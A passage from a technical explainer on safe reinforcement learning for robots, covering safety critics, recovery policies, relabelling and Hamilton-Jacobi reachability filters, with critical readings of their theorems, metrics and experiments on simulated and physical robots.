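The terms on the right are:

- $\chi$, the permitted failure rate.
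- $\zeta$, the error from estimating the old policy's failure rate from a limited number of samples. It shrinks as the robot collects more of them.
- $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, the allowance for the critic's deliberate caution. $\Delta$ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates how much riskier the new policy's actions are than the old policy's. The term has a minus sign because a cautious critic leaves room for other errors.
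- $U$, which covers the change from the old policy to the new one. $\delta$ limits how far one update can move the policy. $\epsilon_C$ is the largest difference, in any state, between the average risk of the new policy's actions and the old policy's usual risk. (It is unrelated to the threshold $\varepsilon$.)

Bharadhwaj and colleagues describe the resulting bound as a small number that depends on $\chi$. Their own settings give a different picture. They used $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, and the only value they can guarantee for $\epsilon_C$ in advance is 2. The value of $U$ is then

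$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02} \times 0.99 \times 2}{0.0001} \approx 2{,}800$$

A probability can't exceed 1, so a limit of 2,800 rules nothing out. The caution term could cancel it only if $\Delta$ were about 28, but the critic's scores are capped at 1. The bound could still be informative if $\epsilon_C$ is tiny in practice, but keeping $U$ below 0.05 would require $\epsilon_C$ to be under about 0.00004. The theorem gives a reason for small updates and a cautious critic, but it doesn't guarantee a failure rate at these settings.

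The limit of 100 draws weakens the guarantee further. The proof assumes that every action the robot takes has passed the filter, but after 100 rejected draws the robot takes one that has not. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks the guarantee early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate.

### Results from five simulated tasks

The case for Conservative Safety Critics therefore rests on its experiments. Bharadhwaj and colleagues used five simulated tasks. In two, a simple point agent and a car had to reach a goal without spending too long in traps. In two more, a robot arm had to push a block across a table without toppling it in one task, or without letting it leave a marked area in the other. In the last, a four-legged Laikago robot had to walk without falling. Because walking was so difficult, they started every method from a controller that could already stand.

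Their method cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better task reward. The comparison included constrained policy optimisation, a standard method for training under constraints, and a simple penalty of 10 for each failure. They ran each method with four random seeds, which is few for results this variable.

The trap tasks also tested what happens when the violation signal comes late. The signal stays at 0 for the agent's first 24 steps in traps and changes to 1 only on the 25th, when the agent "dies." In a separate experiment on the car task, Bharadhwaj and colleagues gave the critic a signal for every step in a trap. Their method again had far fewer failures than the alternatives, though they note that this test is easier.

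Like SQRL, this method adds a Lagrangian penalty to its filter, so the 50% reduction doesn't show what rejection alone achieves. Ascari and colleagues compared their filter with a Lagrangian method without a filter. On the larger map of their simulated city, filtering with a critic that learned during the task led to 83% fewer violations than the Lagrangian method, and both methods consistently solved the task. However, their agent chooses among fixed routines, so the filter doesn't have to sample from a continuous range of movements to find a safe one.

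### The policy has to propose something safe

When actions are continuous, a filter can choose only from the candidates sampled from the policy. If each draw has probability $p$ of giving an acceptable action, the chance that none of $k$ draws is acceptable is $(1-p)^k$. With 100 draws, that chance is 37% for $p = 0.01$ and 90% for $p = 0.001$. The theorem for SQRL avoids this problem by assuming that the policy gives every action some probability, but a robot with time for only 100 draws may still not find an acceptable action.

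Suppose the gripper has to enter the fridge at least 4 centimetres to the left of where the policy usually aims. If the policy's choices follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, 100 draws will include a suitable one about 90% of the time. If the standard deviation is 1 centimetre, the chance falls to 0.3%. Reinforcement learning often narrows this spread as the policy gets better at its task, so redrawing can be less likely to find a safe action for a skilled policy than for a less skilled one. SQRL's training objective counteracts this by rewarding varied actions, which also helps the robot explore.

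When the critic rejects every candidate action, the robot can take the least risky one. If the candidates have risk scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, it takes the one with 0.6. This keeps the robot moving, but the action may still be dangerous. In SQRL's experiments, such actions typically steadied the robot but limited the reward it could earn in the rest of the episode, so a robot may avoid falling without ever finishing its task.

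The problem is worst when the motion needed to escape is very different from the motions used in the task. A policy trained to fetch milk has learned to reach forward, so if the forearm is wedged behind the jar, 100 draws may all push it further in, with only slight variations, when the arm needs to back out over several steps. Shithil and Liu note that a filter with only a critic has to redraw or find some other acceptable action. For their USB task, they instead trained a second policy on 200 recordings of a person steering the arm away from trouble.

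## When does a recovery policy take control, and how is it trained?

A recovery policy provides the escape movements that the task policy has not learned. Its designers have to decide when it takes control and how it learns to return the robot to safety. These decisions are linked because the recovery policy must take over while it can still help.

### Backup policies and full resets

An early example comes from gas turbines. More fuel gives more power, but it can also make the combustion chamber hum, and heavy humming damages the turbine. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) simulates a turbine whose humming is multiplied at each step by twice the fuel level, while the controller can change the fuel level by only 0.05 per step. At a fuel level of 0.9 and a humming level of 1, the reward is 3.2, far above the 1.17 that the best policy averages.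 But the controller can no longer prevent damage. Even if it cuts the fuel as fast as it can, the humming reaches 8.9 on the sixth step, which counts as damage.

Hans and colleagues call a state "supercritical" if no policy can guarantee avoiding damage from there. In a "critical" state, some policy can still guarantee this, but at least one available action causes damage or leads to a supercritical state. Their backup policy leads the system from critical states back to safe ones. A learned safety function estimates the worst reward that will follow if the controller takes a given action and the backup policy then takes over.

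Neither of the two experiments damaged the simulated turbine. One used a simple hand-written backup policy, and the other used one learned from 324 recorded transitions. The learned policy was less safe, so the safety function ruled out actions earlier and the controller explored less. A poor backup policy therefore limits what the robot can learn about its task, even when no damage occurs.

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains a *reset policy* alongside the task policy. The reset policy returns the robot and its surroundings to the starting state, so the robot can practise without a person putting everything back after each attempt. Its value function is low where a reset is predicted to fail, so it can also serve as a safety critic. If the task policy proposes an action with too low a reset value, the reset policy takes over. A person steps in only after a set number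 of failed resets.

In simulation, an arm pushing a puck eventually earned the same reward as with ordinary training, with half as many manual resets. A running robot that could fall off a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets as with ordinary training.

However, full resets use at least half of the robot's steps, because each reset in the method's pseudocode runs for as many steps as a full attempt. The rule also forbids harmless actions that can't be undone, so a robot would have trouble learning to pour a glass of milk. In a small grid world with two equally good goals, the reset policy kept the agent away from the goal it couldn't leave.

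Thananjeyan and colleagues based their two-policy approach on work in robust control, which is about designing controllers that keep working under uncertainty. Reset policies inspired their recovery policy, but it only has to reach a nearby state with acceptable risk, rather than perform a full reset. At the fridge, it can draw the arm back a few centimetres and leave the carton where it is.

### Recovery RL step by step

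Before the robot attempts its task, Recovery RL trains the safety critic and the recovery policy on the staged violations described earlier. The robot then repeats the following steps:

1. The task policy proposes an action, $a^{\text{task}}$.
2. The critic scores the proposal. If the score is at or below the risk threshold $\varepsilon$, the robot carries out the proposal. Otherwise, it carries out the recovery policy's action, $a^{\text{rec}}$.
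3. The robot observes the next state, the reward and the violation signal.
4. The algorithm stores the step in two replay buffers, which are stores of past experience for training. The task buffer gets the proposed action and the reward. The recovery buffer, which already holds the staged violations, gets the executed action and the violation signal.
5. The task policy learns from the task buffer, and the critic and recovery policy learn from the recovery buffer.

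The switching rule is

$$a = \begin{cases} a^{\text{task}} & \text{if } \hat{Q}(s, a^{\text{task}}) \le \varepsilon \\ a^{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Because the critic scores the proposed action and not just the current state, the recovery policy can take over before a risky movement begins. The check repeats at every step, and the task policy regains control as soon as it proposes an action that passes, so a handover may last one step or many. The robot carries out the recovery policy's own actions whatever the critic's score.

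Thananjeyan and colleagues trained the recovery policy in two ways. The *model-free* version is a network that outputs a single action for each state. Gradient descent adjusts its weights to lower the critic's score for that action. The critic is the network's only source of information about safety, so if the critic wrongly gives a dangerous movement a low score, the recovery policy learns to make that movement.

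The *model-based* version plans. It first learns a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. At each step, the planner imagines many action sequences and looks for the one with the lowest total risk:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{H} \hat{Q}(\hat{s}_{t+i},\, a_{t+i})$$

Here $\hat{s}$ is a predicted state and $H$ is the planning horizon, which was between 5 and 15 steps. On the tasks without camera images, the planner samples 400 sequences, keeps the best 40, samples new ones around those, and repeats this for five rounds. The robot carries out the first action of the plan, then plans again. A plan's total includes the scores of several predicted states, so one wrong score affects the choice less than in the model-free version.

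### Why the task policy learns from the action it proposed

When the recovery policy takes over, the robot executes a different action from the one the task policy proposed. Recovery RL trains the task policy as if the robot had executed the proposed action, which is called *relabelling*. Without relabelling, the task policy can get stuck.

Suppose the robot gets a reward of −1 for every step until it has the milk. Without discounting, the value of an action is then minus the number of steps left. With the gripper next to the jar, the task policy can push forward, which it wrongly estimates will take 5 steps, or go around the jar, which takes 8. It proposes pushing forward. The critic rejects this, the recovery policy pulls the arm back one step, and the task policy moves it forward again, so the robot has used two steps to return to where it was.

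If the task buffer recorded the executed action, it would contain "pull back" and its result, but nothing about pushing forward from beside the jar. The estimate for pushing forward would stay at −5, which is still higher than −8, so the task policy would keep proposing it.

With relabelling, the buffer records that *pushing forward* left the arm one step further back. The estimate drops from −5 to −7 after the first round trip and to −9 after the second. Going around the jar, at −8, is now the better choice.

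The relabelled record misstates what the arm did, but it accurately describes the task policy's situation, in which proposing a risky action leads to the recovery policy pulling the arm back. The critic and recovery policy have to learn from what the arm actually did, so their buffer keeps the executed action. In an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a method, Thananjeyan and colleagues switched off relabelling, and the robot then rarely completed its task of pulling one block out from among others.

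With relabelling, a task policy that is always pulled back in time learns that risky proposals waste time, not that they break jars, so it may be dangerous without its recovery policy. The task policy's environment also keeps changing as the critic and recovery policy learn, so the critic may accept a proposal one day and reject the same one the next. Thananjeyan and colleagues argue informally that the task policy's usual learning guarantees still hold, but they assume that the critic and recovery policy stop changing after pretraining.

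### Six simulated tasks and a surgical robot

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks with ten random seeds each. In three, a point on a flat map had to reach a goal without touching obstacles or walls. In the fourth, the agent had to get through a maze using only images. In the last two, a gripper had to lift a red block from among others without tilting any block by 15 degrees or more. One of these two tasks also had a second arm sweeping through the workspace.

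Recovery RL compared its method with six alternatives. One ignored violations, and another subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation. The other four, including SQRL, used a safety critic to train a single policy for both reward and safety. All the methods learned the task with the same basic algorithm, and those with a critic used the same kind, pretrained on the same staged violations. The comparison therefore comes close to isolating the effect of how a method uses its critic.

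The comparison between Recovery RL and the alternatives is not completely controlled. Recovery RL also learns a recovery policy from the staged violations, and its model-based version learns a dynamics model from them. Thananjeyan and colleagues chose the critic's discount factor and threshold to suit Recovery RL, then used the same values for the alternatives. On the simpler block task, the model-based version had its own discount factor (0.85) and threshold (0.35), while the alternatives used the values chosen for the model-free version (0.75 and 0.25).

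The main measure was the ratio of successes to violations over all of training. Recovery RL had the best ratio on all six tasks, between 2 and 20 times that of the next best method. On the maps and mazes, both the model-based and model-free versions beat every alternative. On the block tasks, only the model-based version clearly did, and the model-free version did much worse.

The physical test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a cable-driven surgical robot with delicate arms. The robot had to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 millimetres of a target without touching red printed obstacles, using only a small overhead camera image. The model-free version of Recovery RL had a ratio of successes to violations about three times that of the next best method. This evidence is weaker than the simulation results because each method had only three runs, and Recovery RL was compared only with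 a plain Lagrangian method and one that ignored violations. Recovery RL also did best on a second physical task, where the obstacle was an invisible forbidden zone.

Thananjeyan and colleagues add 1 to both counts in the ratio of successes to violations to avoid dividing by zero. A robot with 999 successes and 24 violations then scores 40, while one with 49 successes and no violations scores 50, despite having about a twentieth as many successes. The first violation halves the score. The researchers tuned every method to maximise this ratio, which gives them all the same target, but someone willing to accept a few more violations in exchange for more successes might rank the methods differently. On the block task with the sweeping arm, for example, one of the alternatives completed the task more often than Recovery RL. The separate counts mostly support the result, with Recovery RL among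 the safest methods on every task and usually among the most successful.

The ratio also leaves out the hundreds of staged violations. Most of the alternatives trained on the same violations, so leaving them out hardly affects the ranking, but it understates how many objects the method would break.

In the ablations described earlier, on the simpler block task, pretraining on staged violations mattered more than updating the critic and recovery policy afterwards. On the same task, Recovery RL was also less sensitive to its risk threshold than the penalty methods were to the size of the penalty.

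All of these networks were small. For the tasks without images, the policy has two hidden layers of 256 units. That is roughly 70,000 weights, about a hundred-thousandth of OpenVLA's 7 billion. Recovery RL also updates the task policy after every action, which would be hard to keep up with a model as large as OpenVLA.

### When recovery was already under way

Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked which policy was in control when violations happened. If the recovery policy was in control, the critic had detected the danger but the recovery had failed, whereas a violation under the task policy meant the critic had not detected the danger.

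| Task | Violations during model-free recovery | Violations during model-based recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Block extraction | 95% | 98% |
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze seen through images | 72% | 58% |
| Block extraction with sweeping arm | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | not tested |

In the first three tasks, most violations happened while the recovery policy was in control. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, because a robot with a weak recovery policy could call a person instead. But some of these violations followed alarms that came too late for any policy to help. On the maze, the settings gave only two steps of warning before a collision that was certain to happen, and a person could rarely intervene that quickly.

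On the surgical robot, the only physical robot in the study, every violation happened while the task policy was in control, so the critic missed all of them. A better recovery policy or a person on call to take over would not have prevented any. The critic on this robot had to rely on camera images.

### Recovery for legged robots

Falls are expensive for walking robots, and recovery is fairly easy to define because the robot has to slow down or stand up straight. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot in four skills, including pacing and two-leg balancing, with a recovery policy that intervened as little as possible. In simulation, their method led to 48.6% fewer falls than the comparison methods, with similar or better reward. The real robot fell fewer than five times in 115 minutes.

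In *Agile But Safe*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) aimed to make a four-legged Unitree Go1 run through cluttered spaces at up to 3.1 metres per second. They first trained a fast policy in simulation, then ran it for 200,000 episodes and trained a value network to predict whether it would reach the goal without a collision. The fast policy was fixed by then, so the network didn't have to adapt to new behaviour.

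Their recovery policy learns only to match a commanded velocity as quickly as possible, even from a sprint, and doesn't perceive obstacles. When the value network predicts trouble, an optimiser searches the velocities that the network rates as safe for the one that brings the robot closest to the goal, and the recovery policy carries out that command. The robot can therefore keep making progress during a recovery, for instance by slowing down and swerving.

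He and colleagues tested this in simulation with eight obstacles packed more tightly than in training. For comparison, they trained a single policy with PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common learning algorithm.

| Controller | Reached goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Average speed in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
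| Fast policy with recovery | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s |

The recovery policy cut collisions by 16 percentage points but raised successes by less than 2. In most of the runs that no longer ended in a collision, the robot didn't reach the goal either, and it often got stuck in front of the obstacles. That is still a good trade for a robot that could hit someone. Compared with PPO-Lagrangian, the recovery system had fewer collisions and was about 50% faster in successful runs.

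The two approaches can also be combined. When He and colleagues added the value network and recovery policy to the PPO-Lagrangian policy, its collision rate fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, but it reached the goal less often, in 70.5% of runs.

He and colleagues tested each controller on the real robot ten times in each of three places, and the recovery system succeeded in nine or ten trials in each place. In a dim corridor, its only collision happened because the vision network failed to detect an object. The robot also dodged moving people and a stroller, even though the value network had trained only with stationary obstacles. They warn that an object moving faster than the recovery policy can react may still hit the robot.

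### A weak recovery policy can be worse than none

A recovery policy that fails occasionally can still lead to many falls if the robot uses it often. If each recovery has an 8.7% chance of failing, independently of the others, the robot has a 60% chance of falling at least once in ten recoveries.

In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) measured that failure rate for recoveries of a simulated four-legged "ant". They used PPO, which improves a policy using actions it has just taken and assumes that this policy chose them, an assumption that recovery steps break. They argue that relabelling suits Recovery RL's learning algorithm, which can reuse experience from other policies, but distorts PPO's updates.

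SafeExplorer leaves recovery steps out of the task policy's main update, but what happens during a recovery still counts for or against the earlier actions that led to it. SafeExplorer also trains the task policy to imitate the recovery policy's actions, using only successful recoveries.

During training, the ant fell about 37,600 times with ordinary PPO and about 52,000 times with a PPO version of Recovery RL, which had a recovery policy. With SafeExplorer, it fell 866 times and earned about ten times as much reward as with PPO. SafeExplorer reached the researchers' target reward in all ten runs when it imitated only successful recoveries, but variants without that restriction reached it in at most two of ten.

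Unlike the original, the PPO version of Recovery RL has no learned safety critic, and its recovery policy takes over whenever the body is too far from an upright pose. The result is therefore weak evidence about the original method, but it shows that adding a recovery policy can increase falls. On a simulated Go1, where the recovery policy was more reliable, the same version reduced falls from about 17,500 to 1,750, although it earned much less reward than SafeExplorer.

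SafeExplorer's advantage over PPO shrinks when falls during the recovery policy's training are included. Without those falls, SafeExplorer had 43 times fewer falls than PPO on the ant and 21 times fewer on the Go1. With them, Daneshmand and colleagues put the reductions at 2.0 and 2.8 times for a single training run. The benefit grows if later training runs can reuse the recovery policy. The researchers recommend testing how often the policy succeeds before relying on it, because some weak recovery policies for a two-legged walker led to about three times as many falls as PPO alone. All of these experiments were in simulation.

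### Fine-tuning a robot arm

Recovery RL usually trains its task policy from scratch. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy already trained on demonstrations and improves it on a physical Franka arm. Its method, FARL, replaces the critic with a world model, which predicts what will happen over the next few steps if the task policy continues. If the predicted discounted violations exceed the threshold, a recovery policy acts instead.

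The recovery policy learns from demonstrations of how to avoid or escape dangerous situations. For each task, a person spends 30 to 60 minutes steering the arm by remote control to record successes, recoveries and failures. The world model and recovery policy then stay fixed while the task policy learns.

Li and colleagues tested FARL on three tasks with a physical robot arm, including pushing an object around a wall and kicking a ball on uneven turf without sending it out of bounds. Over 50 training episodes per task, FARL had 73.1% fewer failures on average than the same learning algorithm without the world model and recovery policy. A separate detection system tracked the objects, so the arm's policies didn't have to interpret camera images.

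In simulation, replacing FARL's world model with a critic like the one in Recovery RL increased failures by 92% on a ball-kicking task and by 14 to 32% on three pushing tasks. The smallest of these increases is well within the variation between runs.

Replacing the learned recovery policy with a planner also led to more failures on all four tasks, whereas planning had worked better on Recovery RL's block tasks. This may be because Recovery RL's model-free recovery policy had to learn from the critic's scores how to escape, while FARL's had 120 demonstrations of successful recoveries. The planners also differed, in that Recovery RL's minimised risk, while the one in Li and colleagues' test maximised reward among plans that met a safety threshold.

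FARL also trains the task policy on the *executed* recovery action, which Recovery RL avoids by relabelling. It updates the policy with PPO, so a recovery action that turns out better than expected becomes more likely. At the fridge, the task policy could learn to draw back by itself. This may work for FARL because its task policy can already do much of the task and does not have to discover it between interruptions. Li and colleagues' theoretical argument also assumes that safe actions are, on average, better for the task than the risky ones they replace. That seems plausible when a collision ruins the attempt, but less so when the risky route is just faster.

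Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the same starting policies with three methods that put safety costs in the training objective, including PPO-Lagrangian. FARL earned more reward than all three on every simulated task. For example, it earned 4,594 when pushing an object within a boundary, while the best of the three earned 421. The reported results for this comparison include only reward, so they don't show which method had fewer violations.

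## Should the critic estimate the chance of failure or whether failure can still be avoided?

The safety critics of 2020 estimate how likely a violation is if a particular policy stays in control. A reachability critic estimates whether any sequence of actions could still avoid one. The two estimates can conflict for the same state, and which is more useful depends on what happens after the critic flags a state as unsafe.

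### Two drivers and a wall

Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 4 metres per second with no room to swerve, and its brakes can slow it by 2 metres per second every second. It needs $4^2/(2 \times 2) = 4$ metres to stop. It can stop with a metre to spare from 5 metres away, but at 3 metres a collision is already unavoidable.

A careless driver who brakes only in the last 2 metres will crash from either distance. A *risk critic*, which estimates the chance of a violation under a given policy, correctly gives both states a risk of 1 (without discounting). It also gives a risk of 1 at 50 metres, since this driver crashes from there too. An emergency brake that took over whenever the estimated risk was high would stop the car as soon as it pointed at the wall. Discounting lowers the estimate for a distant crash, but then the discount factor and the risk threshold determine when the brake acts,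 and neither is based on the stopping distance.

A reachability critic's output is the same for every driver: braking can still save the car at 5 metres but not at 3. The careless driver can coast for another quarter of a second, until the car is 4 metres away, and then the emergency brake has to take over.

Knowing that failure can still be avoided helps only if something brakes. In a car without an emergency brake, the careless driver will crash from 5 metres away, so the risk critic's forecast is the useful one. Recovery RL's critic falls between these two kinds of critic because it assumes the robot's actual recovery policy rather than the best possible one.

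In reachability analysis, the *failure set* contains the states in which the violation has already happened. The *unsafe set* also includes every state from which the violation is bound to happen. The car at 3 metres is in the unsafe set but not yet in the failure set. Hans and colleagues' "supercritical" states and Thomas and colleagues' "irrecoverable" states express the same idea.

### The smallest margin along the way

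Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, computes the unsafe set. It starts from a signed safety margin $\ell(s)$, which is positive in acceptable states and negative in the failure set. For the car, this can simply be the distance to the wall. The safety value of a state is the smallest margin the robot will meet from there on if it acts as safely as possible:

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)$$

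With full braking from 5 metres, the margins at half-second intervals are 5, 3.25, 2, 1.25 and 1, so the value is 1. From 3 metres they are 3, 1.25, 0, −0.75 and −1, if a simulator lets the car carry on through the wall, so the value is −1. A negative value means that the state is in the unsafe set. (High values are therefore good here, whereas high risk scores are bad.)

Ordinary reinforcement learning would add up the safety margins over time, so a long, comfortable approach could offset a crash at the end. Taking the minimum margin instead ensures that nothing can offset the crash. *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) describes additive payoffs as unsuitable for reasoning about safety for this reason. Risk critics avoid the problem another way, by counting only violations and ending the episode at the first one.

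The smallest margin from now on is either the present margin or the smallest later one, which gives a Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \min\left\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(s')\right\}$$

The traditional way to solve it is to divide the state space into a grid and work backwards from the failure set. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) puts the practical limit at about five variables. With 100 grid points per variable, five variables need ten billion points. An arm with seven joints has 14 variables for its joint positions and speeds alone.

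Learning from samples avoids the grid, but the equation above is poorly suited to it because it can have many solutions. If a car is parked 5 metres from the wall and can't move, its next state is the same as its present state. The equation then becomes $V = \min\{5, V\}$, which every number up to 5 satisfies. A critic that started at −7 would stay there, even though the correct value is 5.

Fisac and colleagues solve this with a discount factor:

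$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma\,\min\left\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(s')\right\}$$

For the parked car, only $V = 5$ now satisfies the equation. More generally, each update is a *contraction*, meaning that it multiplies the largest gap between two candidate value functions by at most $\gamma$, so repeated updates converge on a single solution. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues obtain a contraction from a closely related discounted problem in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*. Hsu and colleagues interpret $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability $1-\gamma$ it stops now, and only the present margin counts.

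A network learns this equation just as a risk critic learns its own, with the right-hand side as the target.

### Errors in both directions

Discounting can make the critic too optimistic. The discounted value averages the present margin with a minimum over later ones, so it is never lower than the true value but can be higher. For the doomed car at 3 metres, with half-second steps, the discounted value is −0.30 at $\gamma = 0.9$, which correctly signals failure. At $\gamma = 0.8$ it is +0.31, which wrongly marks the car as safe. Developers can raise the discount factor towards 1 during training, or treat a state as safe only if its value is some way above zero. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls Fisac and colleagues' way of inserting the discount ad hoc.

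Another error makes the critic too cautious. When actions are continuous, the algorithm can't check every one to find the maximum, so it trains a second network, the safety policy, to choose the safest action. Until this policy is optimal, the critic's values reflect what the best policy found so far can do, so some states get negative values even though a better policy could avoid failure from them. The critic's ordinary fitting errors can make it either too cautious or not cautious enough.

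A grid solution guarantees safety if the model of the robot is right, but a learned value does not, because nobody knows where the network is wrong. Fisac and colleagues checked their learned values against exact solutions on small problems, then learned safety policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, for which they had no exact solution.

Hsu and colleagues recover a safety guarantee by treating the learned policy as an "untrusted oracle". A supervising controller uses a model to check the outcome of the policy's actions before relying on them, so safety depends on the model rather than the learned policy.

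They also address the problem that a robot can stay safe by never moving. Their *reach-avoid* critic estimates whether the robot can still reach its goal without a violation on the way. This is stricter than checking separately that it can reach the goal and that it can stay safe, because from some states it can do either one but not both. Their discounted equation also errs on the side of caution. It may rule out a state from which the robot could succeed, but if solved exactly it never accepts one from which the robot can't.

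### Three learning rules on the same data

Chen, Francis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision*, compared the reachability rule with those of SQRL and Conservative Safety Critics. They used two small problems for which the right answer is known in every state. In one, a particle on a line has to stay within a fixed range although its acceleration is limited. In the other, a car that drives at constant speed and can only steer has to reach a circle. (Reaching a goal is the mirror image of avoiding a hazard, so the same method works with the signs changed.)

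All three critics learned from the same random actions. Each critic's score was the probability that it ranked a random safe state as safer than a random unsafe one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect critic. The reachability rule scored close to 1 on both problems and varied little over five runs. SQRL's rule did reasonably well on the particle but not on the car. The conservative rule did worse than SQRL's on both, even though Chen and colleagues tuned it. Their search selected the weakest level of deliberate overestimation they tried, and without any overestimation the rule is the same as SQRL's.

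They chose a ranking measure because SQRL's accuracy depended heavily on the threshold. In theory the threshold should be zero, since the best controller never fails from a safe state. But a trained network doesn't output exact zeros, so someone has to choose a threshold, and on a real robot there are no labels showing which states are truly safe to guide that choice.

The experiment doesn't show which quantity is better to estimate, because Chen and colleagues evaluated all three critics for the optimal safety controller, which is known in these problems. Under that controller, all three critics estimate whether failure can still be avoided, so the results only compare how well each rule learns this. The reachability rule also received more information, since it got a distance at every step while the other two got only a 0 or 1 for failure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue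 that a car can measure its distance to an obstacle more easily than it can collect crashes.

They then combined a reachability critic with a task policy and a safety policy, much as Recovery RL does. On simulated navigation tasks, this led to far fewer violations than PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation, but also to lower task performance. The other two methods have a limit on expected cost that a designer can relax. A reachability critic has no such setting, because it only separates states where the robot can still stay safe from states where it can't.

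Their racing experiments show how much the answer depends on the model of the vehicle. On a simulated 3.8-kilometre circuit, they first computed the safety value from a simplified model of a car and used it to override a learning driver. Early in training, the driver completed close to 80% of a lap, compared with about 5% without the override, though at under 10 kilometres per hour. As the driver learned to go faster, it completed less of the lap. The simplified model's safest response was to brake as hard as possible while steering to the centre of the track, which made the car lose its grip and spin at racing speed. Recovery was smoother with a critic and safety policy trained on the car's camera images and speed.

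### A margin for spilled sweets

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) learn the margin from labelled images, because nobody can measure a robot's distance to a spill. They then solve the safety equation inside a world model. They call the result a *latent safety filter* because it works on the latent state, the world model's internal summary of the scene. In their main example, a robot arm lifts an open bag of Skittles. If it pulls the closed end up too quickly, a spill becomes unavoidable before any sweets have left the bag.

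They build the filter in four steps:

1. They train a world model on recorded images and actions. For the Skittles task they collected 1,300 recordings, of which 1,000 showed random movements, 150 showed the arm lifting the bag without a spill and 150 showed it spilling.
2. They label the images in which a failure is visible and train a small classifier on the latent states. Its output is positive for safe states and negative for failures, and takes the place of the distance to the wall.
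3. They train a critic and a safety policy on the discounted equation using *imagined rollouts*. Each rollout starts from a recorded scene, and the world model predicts what follows, so the real robot spills nothing more.
4. At run time, the world model predicts the result of the task policy's next action. If the critic's value for that result is above a small margin, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the safety policy acts.

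The labels cover only the failure set, and the safety equation extends them to the unsafe set. In a simulated test, the robot replayed a recorded sequence of actions that knocked over some blocks. The critic's value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected a failure at step 28, when they had fallen.

When a world model predicts several possible outcomes, the method averages their values. An action with a 90% chance of a value of +1 and a 10% chance of −1 then gets 0.8 and passes, even though it leads to certain failure one time in ten. A risk critic would estimate that 10% directly. Nakamura and colleagues suggest taking the worst of several predictions as a more cautious alternative.

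An experiment with a simulated car measured how much accuracy is lost by using images, with an exact grid solution for comparison. Of 250 starting points from which the exact solution could avoid the obstacle, the image-based safety policy avoided it from 240, and a version that was given the car's true position avoided it from 246. When the world model was trained on data in which the car never turned right, the critic classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. In practice, then, the critic's estimate of whether failure can be avoided covers only action sequences whose results the world model has learned to predict.

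### Blocks and Skittles

The simulated manipulation task resembles the one in Recovery RL. A robot has to lift a green block from between two red ones. It may touch, push and tilt the red blocks as long as neither falls over. The task policy had learned with a penalty for knocking them down, and Nakamura and colleagues ran it 50 times with each filter:

| Filter | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Did neither |
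|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL's risk critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL's risk critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

In 50 runs, the latent safety filter had 10 violations and the stricter risk critic had 11, but the robot finished 40 tasks with the filter and only 4 with the critic. Relaxing the critic's risk threshold from 0.05 to 0.1 restored most of the finished tasks but allowed 14 violations. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the risk critic is extremely sensitive to its threshold, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding. However, Nakamura's group reports only one setting for its own filter, so the table doesn't show how sensitive the filter is.

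The SQRL filter in this test also differs from the original. It uses the same world model and failure classifier as the latent safety filter. Its critic scores a policy that always tries to minimise risk, and that policy takes over when the score is too high. Both filters therefore estimate roughly how things will go if the robot acts as safely as it can from here. As in the earlier comparison, the main differences between them are the equation and the signal, which is 0 or 1 for SQRL and graded for the latent safety filter.

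Nakamura and colleagues put the same filter on three controllers for the physical arm, which is possible because a reachability value doesn't depend on which controller is choosing the actions. One controller was a person steering the arm by remote control. The filter stopped the person from jerking the bag upwards, slowed sideways movements and didn't interfere when the person held the bag by its open end.

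The second was a policy trained on deliberately bad demonstrations, in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end after sealing the opening on the inside. Alone, this policy spilled in 11 of 15 runs, often losing most of the bag. With the filter it spilled in 4, and in three of those only one sweet fell out. The third was a policy trained on good demonstrations. It dropped one Skittle in 15 runs with the filter and one without, so the filter did not visibly worsen its performance. The samples are small, and the filter did not prevent spills from unfamiliar bags of M&Ms.

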